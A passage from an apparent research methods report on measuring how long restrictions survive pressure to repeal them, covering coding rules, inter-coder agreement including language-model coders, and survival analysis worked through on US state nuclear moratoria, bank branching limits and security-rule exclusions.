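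Zhu measured how many of the material changes to a safety framework a reader could learn about from the company's own account of the revision, and published two rates from one set of codes. Where the company had published such an account, 64% of changes went unidentified if a vague mention did not count as disclosure, and 30% if it did. Publishing both rates shows readers how much the result depends on that one judgement, and a study of restrictions can do the same by reporting survival rates under two definitions of abandonment.

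### Dating an end that came gradually

If a legislature loosens a ban in year 3, loosens it again in year 6 and repeals it in year 9, the case ends in year 3 under the strict definition and in year 9 under the lenient one. Coders should date every step so that either lifetime can be calculated later. Illinois, for example, lifted part of its ban on new nuclear plants before lifting the rest. The order to Anthropic was also loosened in steps, on a much smaller scale, when the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners before it lifted the controls.

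Even a single step can have several dates. EU negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It appeared in the official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, nearly 12 weeks after the deal. The codebook should use the day the legal position changed, here 27 July, because a deal can still collapse before then.

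A rule that an enforcer quietly stops applying has no exact end date. The last known enforcement action gives the earliest possible end, and the first breach that the enforcer knew about and ignored gives the latest. If a regulator issued its last fine in March 2011 and first tolerated an open breach in June 2014, the rule ended at some point in those 39 months. The coder should enter both dates, and the study should calculate survival with each. Bommarito's *Codebook* has a field that marks every adoption date as exact, known to the month, known to the year, a range or unverified. A study of lifetimes needs the same field for end dates.

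### Rules that come back

When an enforcer drops a restriction and later restores it, the first case ends on the day of the repeal and the restoration opens a second case, linked to the first. Suppose a state bans a technology in 1990, repeals the ban in 2005 and adopts it again in 2007. Merging the two periods would wrongly record an unbroken ban since 1990, and counting only the first would leave out the ban's return. The study should give survival rates for first periods alone as well as for all periods, since two bans in one state are not independent evidence.

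Very short gaps need an exception. A judge may suspend a rule for three weeks while she considers an appeal, or a legislature may miss a renewal deadline and fix the mistake the next month. If the same text returns within 90 days, the coder can treat the gap as a suspension and continue the old case. The codebook has to set this limit before anyone looks at the gaps. The limit should probably be shorter for AI models, because a company could release a model during a 90-day gap, and restoring the rule would not bring back any weights it had published.

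If an enforcer announces a suspension with an end date and doesn't resume enforcement by then, the coder changes "suspended" to "withdrawn" and records the day the suspension began as the withdrawal date. Waiting for a formal repeal would add years to the recorded lifetime of a rule that had stopped binding anyone.

### Do two coders agree?

Even clear rules leave room for judgement, so a study has to show that its codes do not depend on who assigned them. The researcher first tests the codebook on cases outside the sample, then freezes it by publishing a dated copy and making no further changes. Two people independently code every case. A third, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements from the documents and records the reason for each decision. The adjudicator should not know the cost scores, for the same reason that the cost coders should not know the fates.

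Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well this has worked. If nine restrictions in ten survive, two coders who write "survived" every time will agree perfectly without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders disagree, and *D*ₑ is the share expected if their codes were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

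Suppose two coders each judge ten restrictions. They agree that four lapsed and four survived, and they disagree on two, so *D*ₒ is 2/10, or 0.20. That makes 20 codes, ten of each kind. Each code differs from ten of the other 19, so the chance that two codes drawn at random differ, *D*ₑ, is 10/19, or 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53 = 0.62.

Now suppose the coders agree that eight restrictions survived and again disagree on two. Raw agreement is still 80%, but the pool holds 18 codes of "survived" and two of "lapsed". Two codes drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (18/20) × (2/19), or 0.19, and alpha is about −0.06. The coders did slightly worse than chance because whenever one saw a lapse, the other did not. In a less extreme, real example, Zhu had 249 disputed commitments coded a second time. The two sets of codes agreed 93% of the time on whether a change was material, but alpha was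 only 0.43 because nearly all of the changes were material.

By convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports tentative ones. The 0.62 above is below both thresholds. Alpha is also uncertain in small samples. One of Zhu's comparisons, on 33 items, gave 0.59 with a 95% range from 0.30 to 0.82, or from useless to good agreement. A study should double-code all its cases if resources allow, and should calculate alpha before the adjudicator resolves the disagreements.

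It should also calculate alpha separately for the strict and lenient definitions, because coders may agree on one and not the other. In Zhu's study, nearly all the disagreements about disclosure were between "announced" and "partially announced". Second coders matched Zhu's codes on 76% of items when choosing among three levels of disclosure, but on 94% when only separating silence from any mention. Coders of restrictions will probably agree more often on whether a legislature repealed a ban than on whether an amendment loosened it. If so, the lenient rate will be more reliable than the strict one, even where the strict one is more informative.

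### Language models as coders

Zhu used a Claude model for the first pass over all 710 commitments, then ran it three more times from scratch. The runs agreed closely, with alphas of at least 0.90 on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment, and 0.86 on whether the company had announced the change. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and reached at least 0.92 against Zhu's own codes on the first two questions. These are good results for a task much like coding what happened to a restriction.

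On disclosure, which takes more judgement, the models agreed more with one another than with Zhu. The three runs' agreement with his codes was only 0.69 to 0.71, because they used "partially announced" far more often than he did. Zhu then re-examined every commitment on which a run had disagreed, had new model instances recode those commitments without seeing the earlier answers, and changed 125 of the disclosure codes. Agreement rose to about 0.85. Zhu may have been correcting real mistakes, but revising his codes wherever a model's differed would tend to raise agreement even if the model was wrong. As Zhu acknowledges, no second person coded the documents independently, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

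High agreement between runs of one model is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since all the runs can share a mistake. Zhu cites research in which a language model labelled texts more accurately than crowd workers. In other research Zhu cites, accuracy varied so much between tasks that researchers needed to check each new use against human labels. A study of restrictions should have two people code a random sample of perhaps 100 cases before they see any model's answers, and report how well the model agrees with them. It should also use models from more than one developer. All of Zhu's model coders came from Anthropic, whose frameworks were among the documents.

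Models can also return no data at all. Of the 864 attempts in Bommarito's file of data extracted from moratorium documents, 338 ended in an error. He kept these failures in the file so that users can see what is missing. In his finished inventory, 62 of the 222 rows still contain at least one detail that he could not fully confirm from primary sources.

A model's memory of famous cases is less of a problem here than in scoring how much a restriction reduced usefulness, because the coder, whether a person or a model, is supposed to know what happened to the restriction. But a model may rely on its memory instead of the documents and record a repeal that never happened. Zhu required a verbatim quotation for every code and checked 2,130 quoted passages against the originals. This catches invented evidence, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support its code.

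## How are survival rates computed from the coded cases?

Once coders have dated each restriction and recorded what happened to it, a researcher can calculate the survival rate by hand. US state restrictions on new nuclear plants are good practice because they are old enough for some to have ended and few enough to list in full.

### Sixteen states

Few of these laws forbid nuclear plants outright. Lovell (2006) reviewed other states' laws for a Wisconsin legislative committee in *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* and found a flat prohibition only in Minnesota. Most of the other states set conditions. Some require voters or the legislature to approve each plant. Others first require an approved way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. The United States still has no permanent disposal site, so the waste condition has in practice worked as a ban.

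Published counts of these states range from eight to 20, but they are consistent with one another. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024), 16 states have restricted nuclear construction since the 1970s. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the industry's main lobbying body, divides the same 16 into six that have repealed their restrictions, eight that keep full restrictions and two that keep partial ones. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) counted 13 after the first three repeals, and the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear's *2024-25 State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025) counted 12 after the fourth. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* counts 14, which is consistent with the total of 16 if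 it leaves out the two states with partial restrictions.

Lovell's list has 20 states because he used broader criteria. It includes Pennsylvania for requiring proof that a coal plant would be impossible or more expensive, and Florida for a law that actually helps utilities recover the cost of new reactors. The other 16 states are also on the list. Lovell compiled his list ten years before the first repeal, so he could not have chosen states by whether their laws lasted.

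| State | Adopted | What happened | In force, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1973 | Repealed 2026 | No |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | | Yes |
| California | 1976 | | Yes |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | | Yes |
| Wisconsin | by 1986 | Repealed 2016 | No |
| Illinois | 1987 | Eased 2023, repealed 2026 | No |
| Minnesota | 1994 | | Yes |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Repealed 2022 | No |
| Kentucky | by 2006 | Repealed 2017 | No |
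| Montana | by 2006 | Repealed 2021 | No |
| Hawaii, Maine, Oregon, Vermont | by 2006 | | Yes |
| Connecticut | by 2006 | Eased 2022 and 2025 | Partly |
| New York (Long Island) | by 1998 | | Partly |

"By 2006" means that the law was on Lovell's list. A full study would replace these entries with exact years from the states' printed session laws. New York's date is inferred from its law, which defines the restricted area by the franchise of the Long Island Lighting Company, a company that went out of business in 1998. The years for Minnesota and West Virginia come from published ages, which can be rough. For example, NEPM's *Power moves and penny pinches* (2026) gives the age of the 1982 Massachusetts law as 45 years when it was 44. Sources disagree more about New Jersey. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026) traces the restriction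 to a 1973 law, while WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities* describes a 40-year moratorium, which would have begun in about 1986.

Four states need a coding decision. Illinois allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts, about a quarter the size of a large one, in 2023 and lifted the rest of its ban in 2026. Its restriction therefore lapsed in 2023 under the strict definition and in 2026 under the lenient one. *Where states stand on nuclear* (Hartman, 2026) dates the final repeal to 2025, probably because legislators voted for it then, but the codebook uses the date the repeal took legal effect.

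Hartman also counts Connecticut as a repeal, although her employer, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists it as partly lifted. Connecticut exempted the site of its one working plant in 2022 and let other towns opt in from 2025. A developer still can't build in a town that has not agreed, so "weakened" is the better code.

New Jersey still requires a permit for a nuclear plant, but according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026), the state replaced a waste-disposal standard that no plant could meet with a storage standard that plants can meet. The restriction in the table is the bar on new plants, which this change removed, although a coder might call the new standard a looser replacement. Kentucky's repeal was similar.

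New York's law is much narrower than the others. The statute, as reproduced in Brilliant Maps' *9 States Currently Ban All New Nuclear Power Stations In Their State* (2024), bars only the Long Island Power Authority, a public utility, from building or running a nuclear plant in its area. The Nuclear Energy Institute says New York conditionally lifted a statewide moratorium "decades ago". That would be an early lapse, but neither the institute nor the Energy Department includes it in its list of repeals.

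Legislators in several of the eight states with full restrictions tried to change those restrictions in 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reports that a bill to end California's moratorium became a bill to study advanced reactors, which passed in September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). Minnesota also paid for a study and kept its ban, according to Nuclear News' *State news* (2026). Massachusetts came closest to repeal. NEPM's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026) describes a House energy bill of more than 100 pages that includes one line repealing the 1982 law. The Senate passed its own version of the bill in July. Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026) reports that the committee meant to reconcile the two versions had met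 only once, and that the bill dies without an agreement by 5 January 2027.

Ten of the 16 restrictions (63%) were still at least partly in force at the end of November 2026. Under the strict definition, Connecticut and New York had lapsed too, which left eight (50%). The calculations below use the lenient definition.

### Why not average the finished cases?

A simple estimate of how long these restrictions last is the average duration of those that have ended. Four of the six repealed laws have a usable adoption date. West Virginia's lasted 26 years, Illinois's 39 and New Jersey's 53. The Energy Department says only that Wisconsin's lasted more than three decades, so this calculation provisionally uses 31 years. The average is 37 years.

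But the four dated laws that are still in force are already 32, 44, 50 and 52 years old, or 44.5 on average, so 37 years is too low. Counting their present ages as final lifetimes raises the average to 41 years, which is still too low because none of the four has ended.

Statisticians call these cases censored. Minnesota's law is censored at 32 years, meaning its lifetime is at least that long but its full length is unknown. Every study of recent restrictions will have many censored cases, so it needs a method that uses the years observed so far without guessing how many remain.

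### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The standard method is named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who published it in 1958. It splits a long lifetime into steps. To reach the age of 39, a restriction must first get past 26, then past 31, and so on. The researcher estimates the chance of surviving each step from all the restrictions that reached it, and multiplies:

S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every age up to *t* at which a restriction ended

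Here *d* is the number of restrictions that ended at that age, and *n* is the number still in force and under observation just before that age. A censored case counts in *n* until its present age and then drops out.

For the eight dated states, the calculation has four steps.

| Age | State | *n* | *d* | 1 − *d*/*n* | S(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | West Virginia | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 31 | Wisconsin | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
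| 39 | Illinois | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 53 | New Jersey | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

All eight laws lasted at least 26 years, so West Virginia's repeal removes one of eight. Wisconsin's removes one of the remaining seven. Minnesota's law is only 32 years old, so it drops out of the count at that age, leaving five laws, of which Illinois's ends at 39 years. The estimated survival rate at 39 years is therefore 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5, or 60%.

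Wisconsin's uncertain date has little effect on the curve. If its law had lasted 38 years instead of 31, the estimate at 39 years would be 58%. The curve is much more sensitive to New Jersey's date. New Jersey repealed its law after 53 years, and no other law had been followed for that long, so this one repeal takes the curve to zero. If the restriction had begun in 1986, as WHYY's figure implies, New Jersey would have been one of four cases remaining at 40 years, and the curve would have ended at 45%. It is sensible to stop the curve where fewer than about five cases remain, which here is at 39 years.

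The 60% estimate is probably also too low for the whole group of 16. The eight dated states include four of the six repeals but only four of the ten survivors, and one likely reason is that reporters mention a law's age when someone is trying to repeal it. If the six undated surviving laws were all adopted by 1987, and Kentucky and Montana repealed theirs when the laws were between 32 and 39 years old, the estimate for all 16 at age 39 would be about 67%. Leaving out cases because their dates are hard to find can therefore bias the result as much as leaving out failures.

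### Restrictions first observed when old

The calculation above assumes that the data would include a repeal of any of the eight laws at any age. That is false if the study relies on Lovell's list. New Jersey's law was already 33 years old when he wrote his memo in 2006. If the state had repealed it at 20, it would not have been on his list. Statisticians call a law first observed partway through its life a late entry, and counting its survival from age zero reintroduces the length bias of a snapshot.

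The correction counts a restriction in *n* only at ages when it was under observation. New Jersey's law enters *n* at age 33, Rhode Island's at 32, California's at 30 and Massachusetts's at 24. At age 26, when West Virginia's law ended, only five laws were under observation: those of West Virginia, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Illinois and Massachusetts.

| Age | *n*, uncorrected | *n*, corrected | S(*t*), uncorrected | S(*t*), corrected |
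|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 8 | 5 | 88% | 80% |
| 31 | 7 | 5 | 75% | 64% |
| 39 | 5 | 5 | 60% | 51% |

The corrected curve also starts later, at age ten. The youngest of the eight laws was ten years old in 2006, so the list has no information about a restriction's first ten years. The 51% is the share of restrictions that reach age 39 among those that reach age ten.

The choice between the corrected and uncorrected columns depends on whether any state repealed a restriction before 2006. The Energy Department calls Wisconsin the first state to repeal one. If it was, no cases are missing and the uncorrected figures are right. But New York's earlier statewide moratorium suggests that at least one case is missing. Reading the session laws back to 1970 would show whether any are.

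In small samples, late entry can also make the survival estimate fall to zero while most laws are still in force. If West Virginia had repealed its law in 2007, at the age of 11, that law would have been the only one under observation at that age. The formula would give 1 − 1/1 = 0, and every later estimate would also be zero, although 15 other laws were in force. Starting the curve at an age by which several cases have entered avoids this problem.

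### Restrictions that end in other ways

A restriction can also end because a court strikes it down or because the technology becomes obsolete. If the researcher treats these cases as censored, the Kaplan-Meier formula estimates the share of restrictions that would survive if repeal were the only way they could end. This estimate is useful, but people often misread it as showing the share that legislatures will actually repeal.

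Suppose legislatures adopt ten bans. Four become obsolete in year 5, and legislatures repeal three of the other six in year 10. If the obsolete bans are censored, *n* is six in year 10, so S(10) is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. This makes it look as if half of all bans are repealed within ten years, although the true share is three in ten.

To get the true share, the researcher multiplies two numbers at each age and adds up the results:

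share repealed by age *t* = sum of S(just before) × *r*/*n*

In this formula *r* is the number of repeals at that age, and S counts every kind of ending. In the example, 60% of the bans were still in force just before year 10 and half of those were repealed, which gives 30%. Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence, and a study should publish it beside the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The Kaplan-Meier figure is better for comparing the pressure on costly and less costly restrictions, and the cumulative incidence is better for predicting what will happen to a given set of restrictions. The Kaplan-Meier figure also assumes that the obsolete bans would have faced the same risk of repeal as the rest, which is doubtful because people have little reason to campaign against a ban on something they no longer want.

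None of the 16 nuclear restrictions is recorded as struck down or obsolete, but a coder in the 1990s might have marked them obsolete because hardly anyone in the United States was building reactors. According to the Energy Department, the two that Georgia completed at its Vogtle plant by 2024 were the first built in the country in more than 30 years. If the coder had closed all the cases in 1995, the study would have missed all six repeals. It is safer to keep a dormant restriction open and record in a separate field, year by year, whether anyone wanted to use the technology.

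### Forty quiet years, then six repeals

The restrictions in this group were 26 to 53 years old when they were repealed, but all the repeals fall between 2016 and 2026. The calendar year therefore predicts repeal better than a law's age does, so the hazard should also be calculated by period, as repeals per state-year (one year of one state's restriction).

| Period | State-years | Repeals | Hazard per year |
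|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006, dated states only | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| 2007–2015 | 144 | 0 | 0% |
| 2016–2020 | 73 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 2021–2026 | 75 | 4 | 5.3% |

Over the whole period there were six repeals in 472 state-years, or 1.3% a year. If the hazard had been constant at that level, about four repeals would have come before 2016 and two afterwards. The chance of no repeals in the first 324 state-years would have been under 2%, and smaller still if the early years of the eight undated laws were included.

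Some people were already trying to end these laws in the quiet period. An Electricity Forum headline from before Wisconsin's repeal reads *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*, though one of the six defeats seems to concern a Missouri rule on who pays for plants under construction. Failure was still common in 2025, when seven states considered changing their restrictions and only Connecticut eased one, according to the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear.

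The later repeals came as demand for electricity was rising fast. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) attributes much of the new demand to data centres, and New Jersey's repeal act refers to "unprecedented load growth". A restriction's record of avoiding repeal can come from a period when there was little pressure to repeal it, though whether rising demand caused the later repeals remains a separate question.

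In a study that closed at the end of 2015, all 16 restrictions would have survived, some for more than forty years. Eleven years later, 38% of them were gone, so readers would have been wrong to expect the next decade to look the same, even if every figure in the study was correct.

The Kaplan-Meier curve does not assume a constant hazard, but it can still hide changes in the hazard over calendar time. It sorts cases by age, so West Virginia's twenty-sixth year (2022) comes before Massachusetts's thirtieth (2012). A forecaster therefore has to decide which period the future will resemble. For one of the ten restrictions that remain, the chance of lasting another ten years is 88% at the pooled rate of 1.3% a year, 66% at the average rate since 2016 and 58% at the rate since 2021. No formula can determine which rate to use, so the researcher should publish all three estimates and explain which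 one she is using and why.

### How much can 16 cases show?

Ten of the 16 restrictions survived, or 63%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 82%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better in small samples than adding and subtracting a standard error. These data alone can't show whether most such restrictions last.

A Kaplan-Meier estimate has its own standard error, from a formula by the statistician Major Greenwood:

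standard error = S(*t*) × √(sum of *d* / (*n*(*n* − *d*)))

At age 39, the sum for the eight dated states is 1/56 + 1/42 + 1/20, or 0.092. Its square root is 0.30, and multiplying that by the survival estimate of 0.60 gives a standard error of 18 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 24% to 96%. The range gets wider at later ages because *n* gets smaller, so the right-hand end of a survival curve is the least reliable part, even though it often looks the most dramatic.

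When none of *n* cases has ended, the standard error is zero, which understates the uncertainty. The true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If each case has a probability *p* of ending, the chance that none of them ends is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For the 16 nuclear restrictions from 2007 to 2015, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/16, or 19%, for the share that might have lapsed over nine years. The exact formula gives 17%. The rule overstates the limit more in smaller groups. If five AI companies have each kept a promise for a year, the rule gives an upper limit of 60% for the share that might lapse in a year, and the exact formula gives 45%. Under either limit, five kept promises are compatible with a yearly lapse rate high enough to end most such promises within two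 years.

The rule also works for yearly rates. With no repeals in 144 state-years, the upper limit on the hazard is 3/144, or 2.1% a year. The hazard after 2015 was 4.1%, about twice that limit. The rule allows for chance in the sample but assumes a constant hazard, and here the hazard rose.

### States that copy one another

All of these ranges also assume that the cases are independent, but state laws are not. Lovell found that California, Connecticut, Illinois and Kentucky all required federal approval of a "demonstrated (or demonstrable) technology or means" of waste disposal, and legislators in four states are unlikely to have chosen that wording independently. Wisconsin's legislators also wanted to know what legislators elsewhere had done, which is why Lovell wrote his memo.

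Eleven of the states on Lovell's list also made new plants conditional on some finding about nuclear waste. Opening a permanent federal disposal site would meet or help to meet that condition in several states at once. Bans that ended this way would have expired on their own terms, so they would not count as lapses, but the study would lose several cases to a single event.

One way to allow for dependence is to reduce the number of cases to an effective number:

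effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the size of each cluster of related cases, and ρ measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 16 states formed four clusters of four with a ρ of 0.5, they would count as 16/2.5, or 6.4, independent cases, and the range around 63% would run from 28% to 88%. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate ρ well, so the calculation is more useful for warning that the range may be too narrow than for correcting it.

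A more concrete check is to leave out one cluster at a time. Five of the 16 restrictions are in New England (Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Vermont), and none of these states has fully repealed its restriction. Without them, the share still in force falls from ten in 16 (63%) to five in 11 (45%). If the three Midwestern states (Illinois, Minnesota and Wisconsin) are left out instead, the share rises to nine in 13 (69%).

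New England's governors also act together. In March 2026 all six, including New Hampshire's, signed a joint statement in favour of exploring advanced nuclear projects, Bloomberg Government reports. If the five states with restrictions then repealed them, the share still in force would drop from 63% to 31%. The formula would count five separate lapses, although the repeals might in effect be a single decision.

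## How can usefulness pressure be told apart from other causes of repeal?

A repeal is evidence that usefulness pressure ends restrictions only if it happened because people wanted the benefits the restriction was blocking. Six states repealed their nuclear restrictions as demand for electricity was rising, which is consistent with that explanation. But a restriction can also end because its opponents won power, because the danger proved smaller than people had feared, or because a substitute made the restricted technology less important.

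One repeal can fit several explanations. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour during an oil shortage in 1974 and repealed it in 1995. The time drivers had lost over those two decades may explain the repeal. But the shortage had ended long before, and Republicans had just won both chambers of Congress after many years out of power. *Undoing Past Policies*, by the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, counts the repeal among that new majority's successes. Nobody can tell from this case alone which explanation is right, so a study needs to cover many restrictions and measure each rival cause.

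### Changes of power

One rival cause that political scientists have measured well is change in the party make-up of Congress. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell followed 2,059 US federal programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme created by a Congress with a substantially different party make-up.

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, studied major laws and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012. No official list of repeals exists, so they searched old newspapers and reference books (*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, 2015). They then modelled how long laws lasted and found that repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long period in the minority. For the Republicans of 1995, the model implies that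 a rise of one standard deviation in party unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal (an increase of 208%). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, unity made no difference. Because a search for landmark repeals tends to find fights between the parties, these results may exaggerate how partisan the average repeal is.

Their data also contain traces of another cause. Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended, presumably because the danger had passed.

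Carpenter and Lewis reanalysed Lewis's data on agencies, leaving out those that Congress had meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 ended. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare failures, and wait for more evidence because closing an agency is hard to undo. The risk of termination should therefore start low, rise to a peak and then fall. The risk followed this pattern, peaking at about five years, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. In their most flexible model, the risks in years two and five are statistically indistinguishable, and they put the peak at 12 years in their conclusion.

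An agency's hazard of termination was also over 60% higher when one party held both Congress and the presidency. The coefficients imply a hazard about 3.5 times as high, other things being equal, if one party controlled both when the agency began and the other party later controlled both. Carpenter and Lewis could not test whether agencies end because they become expensive to run, because they had no data on operating costs over time.

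These studies show that changes of power matter, but they do not measure usefulness cost, so they cannot show whether it matters too. *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann, 2022) comes somewhat closer because it uses official ratings of programme performance. Changes in party control of Congress affected terminations, while the ratings did not seem to. But a programme's performance is not the same as the benefit that a restriction takes away.

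### From programmes to restrictions

A study of restrictions should record changes of power, including a new chief executive, board or owner at a company. Ragusa's finding that repeals are most likely within ten years of a law's passage is less likely to apply to technology restrictions, since none of the nuclear restrictions with known dates ended before it was 26 years old.

Ragusa explains the ten-year window by arguing that a new subsidy creates recipients who lobby to keep it, because ending it would hurt them badly while saving each taxpayer very little. A safety restriction usually spreads its benefits across the public and concentrates its costs on a few firms, so the best-organised group may be the one that wants repeal. Such a restriction may therefore not become safer from repeal as it ages. However, a ban with no end date stays in force until somebody acts to end it, whereas a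 federal programme can end because Congress stops funding it.

Some restrictions do have organised beneficiaries. Most US states once limited where banks could open branches, which protected small local banks from larger rivals. Kroszner and Strahan's *What Drives Deregulation?* uses a hazard model to explain when states lifted these limits, and it is the closest existing template for the study proposed here. Of the 39 states that still restricted branching through mergers at the start of 1970, all but Iowa had lifted the restriction by 1994. Some of the laws had stood essentially unchanged for more than a century.

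The two economists chose measures for which rival theories make opposite predictions. Where small banks held a larger share of the state's banking assets, the limits protected more inefficient banks and so cost the public more. Those states should have lifted the limits earlier if legislators were responding to that cost, and later if they were responding to the small banks' lobbying. They lifted them later. States with many small firms, which depend on bank credit, lifted the limits earlier, but that result fits both theories.

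So a heavy cost to the public did not by itself bring repeal sooner. This supports coding the restricted party's loss separately from society's and suggests adding a field for any organised group that profits from the restriction. The 38 repeals in 39 states are weak evidence about restrictions in general, since Kroszner and Strahan picked this subject because deregulation had happened. They chose not to use a hazard model for the separate laws against out-of-state banks because states had changed those laws at nearly the same time, and each state's decision altered what the others stood to gain.

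### Exceptions to security rules

Software records let researchers study usefulness pressure in a setting without elections. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Each rule describes suspicious activity on a computer and triggers an alert when it occurs. Many alerts are false alarms that waste analysts' time, so maintainers add exclusions, which stop a rule from triggering in situations they consider harmless. The false alarms create usefulness pressure, and each exclusion slightly weakens a rule to relieve that pressure. The repository keeps every version of every rule, with the date and author of each change.

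Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. An estimated 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three (Kaplan-Meier). Three-quarters of the removals came within a year of the exclusion being added.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest an explanation, which they did not test: people review a rule when it triggers too often, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted another review. One maintainer left a note asking users to replace a broad exclusion with a more specific one, but the exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

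Maintainers also seem not to have reviewed the most consequential exclusions first. Where a rule was the only one covering a type of attack, 63 of 71 exclusions (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) where other rules also covered it. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49), but the smaller group had only eight removals, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

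The counts are approximate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran identified exclusions with a program. One person checked a sample by hand and could not decide on 22.5% of it. Leaving those cases aside, the check confirmed 83% of the exclusions the program had flagged. The program also compares the number of exclusions in a rule instead of tracking each one, so it can record an exclusion as removed when a different one was. If anything, this makes the persistence figures too low.

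The evidence has more serious limits for the claim about restrictions. The 86.7% is the survival rate of the exceptions, not of the rules, and a rule with many exceptions can still catch most of what it was written to catch. An exclusion that removes only mistaken alerts may even improve the rule, as Anthropic's classifiers improved when they made fewer errors. The record also doesn't give the number of false alarms per rule, so it cannot show whether the rules with the most false alarms were weakened the most. It is good evidence that small concessions to usefulness tend to stay in place, so a study of restrictions should record whether each weakening is later reversed.

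### Testing for a cost effect

The basic test is whether the hazard rises with the blind cost scores, but a rival cause can produce the same pattern. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year before a restriction's opponents take power and 10% a year after, regardless of the restriction's cost. If opponents are in power for half of the years that costly restrictions are in force, but only a tenth of the years for low-cost ones, the average hazards will be 6% and 2.8%, so cost will appear to roughly double the hazard even though it has no effect.

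A stronger test is to compare restrictions after their cost jumps, for example when fuel prices rise sharply, with restrictions of similar age, in the same calendar years, whose cost did not jump. Comparing each restriction's years before and after the jump would be biased, because a restriction has to survive until the jump to be included, so its earlier years cannot contain a lapse. If the first group has eight lapses in 100 restriction-years and the second has nine in 300, the annual hazards are 8% and 3%.

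The jump should also have a cause outside politics. A rise in electricity demand from new data centres is a reasonable candidate, but a national rise affects every state at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from those of other changes that year. The researcher therefore needs states where demand rose much faster than elsewhere.

Substitutes offer a test, because they reduce the usefulness lost to a restriction. If that loss drives repeal, repeal should become less likely after a good substitute appears. If it becomes more likely instead, legislators are probably clearing away rules that no longer matter to anyone. A finding that the danger is smaller than people thought, such as one from a new scientific review, leaves the lost usefulness unchanged. If repeals follow such findings whether the loss is large or small, the lower estimate of the danger is the better explanation.

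### The hazard regression

A regression can estimate the effects of cost, enforcement and changes of power together:

*h* = *h*₀ × exp(*b*₁*C* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*CE* + *b*₄*T*)

*h* is a restriction's hazard in a given year. *C* is its position on the five-step cost scale at the start of the year, coded from 0 for step 1 to 4 for step 5. *E* is 1 for a strong enforcer and 0 for a weak one, under a rule fixed in advance. *T* is 1 if control of the enforcer has passed to a different party or management since the restriction began, and 0 otherwise. The baseline *h*₀ is the hazard when *C*, *E* and *T* are all zero, and it can vary with the restriction's age and the calendar period. When hazards are high, statisticians use a close variant of the formula that keeps *h* below 100%.

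Each coefficient answers a different question.

- *b*₁ is the effect of cost under a weak enforcer. If it is 0.5, each extra step multiplies the hazard by exp(0.5), or 1.65. If it is zero or negative, cost does not shorten the lives of weakly enforced restrictions.
- *b*₂ is the effect of a strong enforcer at the lowest cost step only. People often misread it as the effect of enforcement in general.
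- *b*₃ is the amount by which a strong enforcer changes the effect of cost. The conditional version of the claim predicts a negative number. The effect of cost under a strong enforcer is *b*₁ + *b*₃, which should be close to zero if strong enforcement offsets cost almost completely.
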